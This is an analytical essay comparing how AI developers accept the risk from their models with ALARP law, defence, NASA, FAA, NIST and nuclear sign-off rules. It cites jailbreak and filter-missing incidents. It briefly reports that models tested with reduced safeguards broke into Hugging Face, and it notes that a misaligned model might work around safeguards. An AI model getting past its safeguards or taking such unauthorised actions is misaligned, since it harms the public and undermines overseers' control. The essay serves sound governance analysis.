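The jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a safeguard failing after release. The model came off the market for a time because of US export controls, not because of a rule in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic then restored it with a filter against the researchers' method.

Anthropic responded quickly to another failure, which involved stolen access rather than a jailbreak. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the access route the same day. The route had already been open for several weeks, and for about two weeks it had given access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology.

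Outsiders prompted the response in both cases, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found the Claude incidents. A promise to act on reasonable evidence is worth much less if the company depends on other people to find it. With little effort, a company could send a few forbidden test requests through every route to a model each day and check that the filters catch them. Such tests on the contractors' platform would probably have exposed the missing filters within a day instead of eleven months.

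### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two further delays. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

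Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the aim was to let safety measures keep up with development. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that the training delay doesn't affect the availability of current models.

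Anthropic thinks its filters are too weak for its next models but still offers its current models. In June, it had described breaking its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

These positions can be consistent. Suppose the filters let 5% of attackers through, and the current model raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point while the next would raise it by 4 (the figures are invented). The same filters would then leave four times as much risk on the next model, which could put it over a limit the current one meets.

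This explanation works only if Anthropic's concern is what the new models can do. If it has learned that attackers can get past its filters more easily than it thought, the current models are riskier than it believed when it released them, and it should reconsider those releases too. Security concerns also apply to the current models. Thieves would gain less by stealing them than by stealing the next generation, but their weights have been protected by measures that Anthropic doesn't consider good enough for the next models. Any improvements it makes before January should help protect both generations.

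Holding back a new model is much easier than withdrawing one that customers rely on. Anthropic had the added pressure of new shareholders, having made its stock market debut on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic could make its standard for existing models clearer by running the filter tests it sets for the next model on its current ones, and by publishing how far those models may fall short before it restricts access.

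## What would "as low as reasonably practicable" demand?

Anthropic hasn't said how much more it should do to reduce the risk from models it already sells. British safety law addresses such questions with a general rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

### A mining case and the 1974 Act

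The usual wording of the test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a widow sued after a collapse in an underground road killed her husband. According to a 2017 case summary by CASCAIDr, a legal advice charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 made mine owners liable if they didn't keep the roof and sides of such roads secure, unless they could prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and had a defence if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". A precaution is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

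Parliament later used the same test for most British workplaces. Employers must protect their workers, and members of the public who may be affected by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which remains in force, an employer accused of failing in this duty has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to put the burden on the prosecution instead. According to Hansard, the employment minister Harold Walker refused because employers would already have had to consider which precautions were practicable.

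Walker's reason would apply at least as well to AI. A developer knows what its safeguards cost, which ones it considered and why it rejected some of them. An outsider who had to prove that the developer should have done more would first have to get that information from the developer.

### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces most of this law, set out three regions of risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue, such as an emergency crew saving lives. In the tolerable region, the operator must keep the risk ALARP and review it periodically. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE doesn't usually ask for more, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

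HSE gives figures for the boundaries, but only for risks of death.

| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's death | Unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year |
| The death of a member of the public who bears the risk for society's benefit | Unacceptable above about 1 in 10,000 a year |
| The death of a worker or a member of the public | Broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million a year |
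| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Unacceptable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

The last figure comes from a judgment about the industrial installations on Canvey Island, by the Thames. HSE studied the chance of a major accident there, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE warns that its criterion for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit very different risks, such as a crowd crush or a burst dam. It also says that the limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them.

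Operators rarely need the figures because, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, they can decide the great majority of cases by referring to established good practice. If good practice is to put a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. By that standard, Anthropic couldn't have excused the missing filters on its contractors' platform by arguing that few contractors were likely to misuse the model.

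### A worked example

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people (the figures are invented). This chance is half of HSE's limit, so the plant may operate if the risk is ALARP. A new safety system would halve the chance and last 20 years.

Expected deaths prevented = 50 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.05

At £2 million for each death prevented, the system is worth £100,000. The plant must be willing to pay more than that, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under a 2004 draft of HSE's checklist for inspectors, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist*, the operator can rule out a measure only if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". With a factor of 10, the plant must install the system if it costs up to £1 million.

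HSE has no formula for the factor and decides case by case. Its nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The £2 million is close to the current official value. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, about three-quarters of it for the loss of life. Using that figure raises the benefit to about £113,000 and the maximum the plant must spend to £1.13 million. HSE also discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which over 20 years lowers the benefit to about £97,000 and the maximum to about £970,000.

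The plant's operator can't use this calculation alone to reject the system. HSE doesn't accept cost-benefit analysis as the only argument in an ALARP decision, or as a reason to fall below good practice. If similar plants normally had such a system, this one would need it, or something equally good, even if it cost £2 million.

### What an AI developer would have to show

A developer applying ALARP would first ask whether it could remove the hazard altogether, because HSE puts removing a hazard ahead of controlling it. It might leave dangerous virology out of the training data or offer the model only to vetted laboratories. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can remove this kind of knowledge completely, because the training data is so large. The developer would then have to reduce the risk that remained and record everything it had done.

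A developer would also have to explain why it rejected each safeguard, which would have changed some of the decisions described earlier. Before releasing GPT-5 with an unpatched jailbreak, OpenAI would have had to show that the burden of waiting for the patch was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating for Claude Opus 4 wouldn't, on its own, have justified postponing monitoring that the company thought could cut the risk more than tenfold.

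The weaknesses that FAR.AI found in some leading models would be the hardest to justify. For each one, another developer was already using a defence, and HSE would ordinarily expect a company to match good practice before discussing costs.

A developer would also find it harder to use its competitors as a reason for weaker safeguards. HSE gives the example of a railway operator that might raise its fares, which could lead some passengers to drive, a more dangerous way to travel. The operator needn't take this into account, because it doesn't control how people travel and couldn't reliably predict the effect. HSE leaves such questions to the government. By the same reasoning, a developer would be responsible for the attacks its own model made possible, and couldn't weaken a filter on the grounds that attackers would otherwise use a rival's model.

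ALARP wouldn't always be stricter than what companies already do. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 5,000 people, and extra monitoring would halve that chance (again, the figures are invented). The monitoring would prevent an expected 0.25 deaths a year, worth about £566,000. Even with a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most about £5.7 million a year, which is very little for a leading AI company. The computing for OpenAI's new monitoring surely costs far more.

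So for risks well below the limit, developers may have to do little to satisfy the arithmetic. The limit and the requirement to follow good practice would probably do more to change how AI companies behave. In the earlier invented misuse example, there are 0.06 successful attacks a year, each killing 1,000 people. That frequency is 300 times HSE's maximum for accidents that kill 50 or more. If the industrial limit applied, the developer would have to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, regardless of the model's benefits.

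### Does "sufficiently minimize" do the same?

OpenAI's standard requires the company's staff to show that the risk is low enough, but they don't have to show that nothing more is worth doing. OpenAI can therefore leave out a cheap and useful safeguard once it considers the others sufficient. Its chief executive also decides whether the staff have made their case, while a British employer may have to convince a court.

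OpenAI's wording might set a ceiling on risk. It doesn't mention benefits, so a model that fails the test shouldn't pass just because it is useful. But OpenAI hasn't said where its limit is, so it could allow more risk for a more valuable model without outsiders being able to tell. Anthropic's current policy has no ceiling.

OpenAI wouldn't achieve much by simply replacing "sufficiently minimize" with "as low as reasonably practicable". "Grossly" is vague too, and HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to judge it. Critics also complain that ALARP leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The British rule gets much of its force from a regulator that publishes limits, industries that have agreed on good practice, and courts that can convict, none of which a company would have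 if it adopted the phrase but went on judging itself.

### Risks without a track record

A chemical company can look up how often a type of valve has failed. An AI developer has no such records for catastrophes, so it could make almost any safeguard look worthwhile or wasteful by changing the probability it assumes.

Suppose new monitoring would cost £20 million a year and prevent between 0.01 and 10 expected deaths a year (also invented). At HSE's current value and a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £226 million at the top of that range, but only £226,000 at the bottom. HSE expects operators to test their calculations in this way, especially when they want to show that a measure isn't reasonably practicable. Because the operator has to prove its case, a result this uncertain should count against a developer that wants to omit the monitoring.

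HSE also has a procedure for dangers whose likelihood nobody can estimate. If there is good reason to think serious harm could happen, HSE works from credible scenarios and concentrates on their consequences. For example, it may assume that exposure to a chemical that might cause cancer will cause it, and require very strict controls.

AI developers already do something similar when they treat a model as dangerous because they can't rule out that it is, but they are less cautious about safeguards. A developer that followed HSE's approach might assume that a skilled attacker will get past the filters, and then ask whether its other measures would still prevent a disaster. HSE also doesn't treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, although it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds nothing.

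### Extreme harms

Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of a model causing human extinction would seem to make the risk infinitely severe. They suggest ALARP as a solution, since a developer could still release the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

This doesn't work if the harm is infinite, because no cost would then be disproportionate. It can work if the developer gives extinction a finite value, but the answer depends on a probability nobody knows. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At HSE's value for a single death, it would be worth about £18 billion, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £181 billion. If the chance were 1 in a billion, the maximum would be £181 million. No test available to a developer could distinguish those two probabilities.

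In its framework, HSE says that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". A government that saw extinction this way would forbid the activity without doing the calculation. But applying this view to every imaginable route to extinction would also mean banning a great deal of ordinary science, so the government would still need a way to decide which routes were credible.

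### Good practice that hasn't settled

HSE finds good practice in laws, official guidance, technical standards and guidance from trade bodies. It recognises that new hazards may not have established good practice yet, so the operator has to work out from first principles what is reasonable. Good practice for frontier AI is still at an early stage. Developers have published many of their methods, but they haven't agreed on how strong a filter should be or how long it should resist attack.

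Developers could start by comparing their safeguards, as FAR.AI has done. But a whole industry can have poor habits. In 2025, every company might have defended a weak safeguard by saying that its rivals had nothing better. HSE tries to prevent this by checking whether good practice controls the risk and by revising what counts as good practice as technology improves. For AI, somebody would have to do this every few months.

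Feakins and colleagues suggest borrowing "safety integrity levels" from other industries. Engineers using this method assess the risk, then work out how reliable the protection needs to be. AI companies' capability thresholds look similar, but they lack the industry standards behind safety integrity levels. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that safety engineers have long had doubts about these levels.

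### Risks that outsiders bear

HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Nearly everyone a frontier model might harm is a member of the public, and many of them have never used it.

Limits on individual risk would still do little to protect people. If AI-assisted attacks killed 5,000 people worldwide every year, the average person's annual risk would be about 1 in 1.6 million, which is inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. Hardly anyone would call that many deaths acceptable. HSE has a separate criterion for multiple deaths because a risk can be small for each person but intolerable for society.

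It is much less clear what should count as one activity when applying that criterion to AI. For HSE, one activity might be all the chemical units a company runs on one site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. If each AI model had its own allowance of 1 in 5,000 a year, a company with ten models could impose a total risk of about 1 in 500 a year. If the whole industry shared one allowance, someone would have to divide it among competitors.

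*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how American space regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit was close to the sum of the old ones, but it allowed a launch company to accept more danger from debris if it reduced the other two.

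### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want AI companies to define how much risk is too much, as a combination of likelihood and severity. For now, they would use these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would work out which capabilities could push the risk over the limit without better safeguards, then test for those capabilities, which it can measure much more reliably than the risk itself.

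They give good reasons for setting a limit in advance. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to judge the model's risk acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder to do. If the same limit applies to cyberattacks and biological weapons, the company can also see whether it is spending too much on reducing one risk and too little on the other.

But a limit gives the company an incentive to underestimate the risk instead. One remedy they mention is to have different experts estimate each stage of an attack. An expert who estimates only the chance that a terrorist can grow a virus has less opportunity to steer the final result. They also think limits should inform decisions without determining them until estimates become more reliable. A company over its limit might, for instance, have to notify its board or a regulator, which could then veto the release.

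Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't settle what limit to use for AI, because existing limits vary so widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators in different industries and countries accept yearly frequencies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also describe how maritime regulators tried to derive a limit from benefits, which they measured by company revenue. They took the ratio of revenue to deaths in aviation and applied it to shipping. This would be a poor method for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

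*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would connect the limit more tightly to a company's decisions. The company states a risk tolerance, then sets pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company can't reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

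This would make it much easier to catch a company breaking its own rules. The weak point is the link between the test score and the damage, which would rest on surveys of experts. The framework also describes the tolerance as a risk "budget" that developers may use up, whereas under ALARP a company below the limit would still have to take every further reasonably practicable precaution. Regulators could combine the two, as many industries do, by setting a firm upper limit and requiring companies to keep reducing the risk below it.

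ALARP is easier to apply when an AI system has one defined job. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes quantitative tests for complex models, including neural networks, proposed for safety-critical engineering. An engineer considering replacing an established method with a neural network can compare the expected harm and benefit of each. The developer of a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses for which to make that comparison.

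Most of these proposals would have companies set their own limits for now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company already operates with some risk tolerance, so it could state that tolerance even while the science is immature. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should eventually set the limits, because the public bears the risk.

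Britain's experience suggests that a government needn't wait for exact measurements. HSE first published its account of nuclear risks in 1988 because it thought people should know how large the risks were and how the industry controlled them, although some people argued that public discussion would only provoke objections. A government could likewise publish the range of expert estimates of the risk from a single AI model and ask elected politicians whether they would tolerate it, as ministers once did for Canvey Island.

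## Who signs for risk in other safety-critical fields?

Even if a government set a tolerable level of risk, someone would still have to judge whether a particular AI model stayed within it. Weapons programmes, spaceflight, aviation, government computing and nuclear power all have formal rules about who makes this kind of judgment and what they must put in writing.

### A hazard in the Pentagon's matrix

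The US military grades each hazard in a new weapon or vehicle, and the grade determines how senior an official must accept the risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the method. Engineers first choose a severity category. The highest, Catastrophic, covers any mishap that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. They then choose a probability level, from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means a chance below one in a million. A matrix combines the two into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

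Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the top acquisition official of the military service or of the whole department.

Suppose the battery in a new armoured vehicle could catch fire and kill the crew (the example is invented).

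| What engineers have done | Severity | Probability | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Catastrophic | Occasional (likely sometime in a vehicle's life) | High | Top acquisition official |
| Moved the battery away from heat | Catastrophic | Remote (unlikely, but possible) | Serious | Program executive officer level |
| Added an automatic cut-off | Catastrophic | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
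| Fitted a battery that can't burn | None | Eliminated | None | Nobody needs to |

The severity stays the same until the last row because a fire could still kill someone. A potentially fatal hazard can't be rated Low, however unlikely it is. Like Britain's HSE, the department wants engineers to try removing the hazard first. Warning signs and training are its least preferred options, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could kill someone. An AI model's closest equivalent to a warning sign is a usage policy that prohibits customers from making weapons.

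Before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the people who will use the vehicle must formally agree. The representative must be at the same level as the accepting official, which makes it harder for the official to ignore an objection.

Officials also have to accept the risk before tests. If OpenAI had followed this rule, someone would have had to sign for the risk of running its models with reduced safeguards before those models broke into Hugging Face. An acceptance also covers only a particular configuration and operating environment, according to a 2012 briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association. By that logic, Anthropic would have needed a new acceptance before letting contractors use Claude without its biological filters.

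The grading is the weak point, because a programme manager needs a senior official's approval if the fire is graded Remote but not if it is graded Improbable, and so has a reason to want the lower grade. The department prefers real failure data to judgment, but a new design may not have any.

The matrix also doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The department defines acceptable risk as the risk that the right authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition is about as circular as Google DeepMind's "acceptable level". A senior enough official can accept even a High risk.

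Referring the worst risks to a more senior official still helps, because someone who oversees dozens of programmes loses relatively little by delaying one. An AI company would gain less from this arrangement, because even its chief executive oversees a business that may get much of its revenue from a single frontier model.

### NASA's second opinion

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) requires each decision to accept a risk to be made by one accountable manager, not a committee. A technical authority must review the decision. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three kinds of technical authority (engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine) and describes their oversight as independent.

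The technical authority considers whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager is entitled to accept a risk of this size, and whether the risk is acceptable. If a project manager wants to launch with a valve that failed two of its 20 tests, and the technical authority objects, the authority can't cancel the launch. But it must take the decision away from that manager and send it to the next level of management.

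OpenAI lets its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) so that the group can't hold up a release indefinitely. NASA's rule addresses the same problem without letting anyone skip the review, because an objection sends the decision to a higher level instead of blocking it. Even when the technical authority agrees, the manager has to report the decision one level up, because many small accepted risks can add up to a large one.

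NASA also requires consent on behalf of the people who will bear the risk. If astronauts or pilots could be hurt, their official spokesperson and their chain of command must formally consent. The agency's head, the Administrator, consents to risks on behalf of the general public. This consent is weak, since nobody asks the families living under a rocket's path, but the Administrator is at least a public official whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

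The manager signs a form that sets out the case for accepting the risk, the assumptions behind that case and the total risk so far. Staff must review those assumptions at fixed intervals. The case must include a finding that NASA has done everything practical to reduce the danger. This requirement resembles the British ALARP rule.

NASA also applies these requirements to decisions that people don't usually think of as accepting a risk, such as cancelling a planned test or relaxing a safety requirement. The same rule would be useful for AI developers. When Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, someone would have had to sign a statement of how much risk the change might add.

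### The FAA: accepting a risk by doing nothing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and manufacturers, but it also runs air traffic control, so it has risks of its own to accept. Under the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), associate administrators or officials of similar rank decide whether to accept high risks that affect more than one part of the agency. More junior managers can accept lower risks. The specialists who assess a risk advise these managers but don't accept it themselves.

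A planned change, such as a new landing procedure, can't go ahead until a manager has signed for the risk. But if managers know about a hazard in an existing operation and let the operation continue, the FAA treats them as having accepted the risk, whether or not they sign anything.

By the FAA's reasoning, any OpenAI manager who knew of the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach and let the cyber tests continue had accepted the risk, even if nobody made a formal decision.

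If the remaining risk is medium or high, the FAA also expects a monitoring plan that specifies who will watch the hazard, how often and for how long, and what results would show that the precautions are working.

An outside regulator can also end up tolerating a risk it considers unacceptable. As a regulator, the FAA sometimes lacks the legal power or an affordable way to reduce such a risk to an acceptable level. It must then record its reasoning, use the powers it has and keep monitoring the risk.

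### Government computers and expiry dates

Before a US federal agency can run a computer system, a senior official has to accept the security and privacy risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out this process in its *Risk Management Framework* (*Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2*, 2018) and gives its purpose as accountability. The official receives the system's security plan, the assessors' reports and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. NIST's glossary defines this person, the *authorizing official*, as someone who formally assumes responsibility for operating the system.

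NIST explains that the system can't start or keep running without a valid authorisation. The official can set an end date for the authorisation. *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide to the process from the software company Rise8, describes an alternative in which the official sets how often to review the system and decides at each review whether the risk is still acceptable. An AI developer could adopt either method without a new law, since NIST allows private organisations to use its process voluntarily.

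The authorising official may have a stake in approving the system. According to Tenable's *Security Authorization*, a copy of one of NIST's security requirements, authorising officials either oversee the system's budget or answer for the work it supports. Someone who needs a new payroll system may therefore also decide whether it is safe enough to switch on. The official must be a federal employee, though, so a contractor can't accept a risk on the government's behalf.

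### Nuclear power: someone else's permission

A nuclear company can't decide for itself that its reactor's risk is acceptable. In the United States it needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must find that the plant gives the public "adequate protection". British operators need a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation and must also reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). "Adequate" is no more precise than "sufficiently", but the commission decides what it means, rather than the company, which has a financial interest in running the plant.

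An American operating licence lasts for up to 40 years, and the commission can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. The licence limits how the plant may run, for example how much cooling equipment can be out of service. If the plant goes outside a limit, the operator must shut it down or apply a remedy the licence specifies. British licences have no fixed end date, but operators have to review the whole safety case about every ten years.

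AI developers have nothing this strict. If OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk stop being valid, OpenAI itself decides what to do. Even in the EU, a developer can put a model on sale without a regulator's approval.

### How AI developers compare

None of these fields has every feature that a careful designer might want.

| Feature | Where it exists | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
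| More senior approval for greater risk | Defence, FAA | No; the chief executive or a designee decides at both High and Critical | Partly; the board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Not specified |
| A named signatory | Defence, NASA, FAA, government computing | Chief executive or a designee, but no published signature | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body (2025) |
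| Separation from budget and schedule | NASA's technical authorities, nuclear regulators | Not for the chief executive; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Not required of either decision-maker | Not specified |
| Consent of those exposed | Defence and NASA, through representatives | No | No | No |
| Written conditions | All five fields, in different forms | Promised, but no public examples | Reasons in Risk Reports, and some conditions in the 2025 pilot | A safety case, which may stay private |
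| Expiry or fixed review | Government computing, NASA, nuclear power | No expiry; six-monthly check of Model Reports | No expiry; a new Risk Report every three to six months | Not specified |

Anthropic's two decision-makers are the closest match to NASA's manager and technical authority, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what happens if its decision-makers disagree. OpenAI's committee has more power than a NASA technical authority because it can halt a release outright. But it doesn't have to approve every release, so a risky one could go ahead because nobody told the committee about it. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the committee's signature for every model at the Critical level.

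An expiry date would cost very little, since a developer could justify renewing an approval in a page if nothing had changed.

Separation from budget and schedule is more controversial. In November 2025, the Pentagon published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, which proposes that technical experts be "supervised and rated by the program leaders they support", arguing that too many experts who can withhold approval, and too little expertise among them, have caused delays and cost overruns. The strategy also calls for a "mandate to accept more risk".

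Delay is harmful, especially for an army that needs the equipment. But an engineer will find it harder to object when the programme's leader writes their performance review. NASA's rule is a better way to limit delay, because someone more senior decides quickly and the engineer remains free to disagree.

### Challenger and Columbia

Formal sign-off did not prevent NASA from losing two space shuttles. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. All seven people on board died. NASA had recognised in 1982 that the booster joint had no reliable backup seal, and in 1983 it approved a waiver that let the shuttle keep flying. In July 1985, after more damage to the seals, managers formally made the problem a reason not to launch, but the booster project manager waived that constraint before every later flight,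 including Challenger's last.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and a vice-president signed a recommendation to launch. NASA made a terrible decision despite having a named signatory, a written record and a formal review.

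The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found no system requiring managers at every level to consider the waivers. NASA's current rule that accepted risks must be reported upwards addresses this failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A difference that large could easily change who had to sign for a hazard.

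Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, also killing seven people, because insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. NASA's original design requirements didn't allow the tank to shed foam like this, but foam came off on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had photographs, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. NASA approved the next launch anyway, on the grounds that foam wasn't a danger to the flight.

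In writing about Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". Each safe return made the damage look less alarming, although it was only weak evidence of safety. With a 1 in 50 chance of disaster on every flight, the shuttle would still have had a 62% chance of completing all 24 flights before Challenger's last (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62).

AI developers can drift in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-5 with an unpatched jailbreak and, as far as anyone knows, no disaster followed. That makes it easier to accept one in the next model, even if that model is much more dangerous.

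After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the accident board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control all waivers of technical requirements and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created its technical authorities to put this into practice. The recommendation suggests that the main problem was who could grant waivers and what pressures they were under, rather than a lack of paperwork.

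### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Pentagon's severity scale is far too short for frontier AI. Its top category starts at one death, so a model that might help kill ten people would be in the same category as one that might help kill ten million. The grade would then depend entirely on probability, which developers know least about. An AI version would need several more categories at the top.

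Most of these methods were also first developed for accidents, such as battery failures, but an attacker will look for ways around a safeguard, and a misaligned model might too. NASA acknowledges that the likelihood of a deliberate attack is hard to estimate, so it recommends assuming that there is an attacker and estimating how likely the attack would be to succeed. Red-teaming gives AI developers roughly this kind of estimate. It could help them decide how senior the person who signs for the risk should be, though it measures only part of that risk.

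A model also changes more often than a vehicle. Developers adjust its filters, connect it to new tools and offer it to new customers, sometimes within the same week. If every change needed a new signature, officials would soon be signing without reading. It would be more practical to list in each acceptance the changes that cancel it, such as switching off a filter or giving the model internet access.

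Consent is harder to obtain for frontier AI. NASA can ask an astronaut's representative to consent to a risk, and the army can ask the command whose soldiers will drive the vehicle. But an AI-assisted epidemic might kill people in every country, and no company has the authority to consent for them. A government could consent for its own citizens, as the NASA Administrator does, but not for those of other countries.

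The officials who sign for risk in defence, at NASA and in government computing are also public servants. They may badly want a programme to succeed, but they don't answer to shareholders. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI because private companies run many of the plants and an outside regulator decides whether they may operate. But a reactor can run for 60 years, so a review that takes several years is worth the wait, whereas a rival may overtake an AI model within months. An AI regulator would have to decide in weeks, and would need enough experts to do so without relying on the developer's account.
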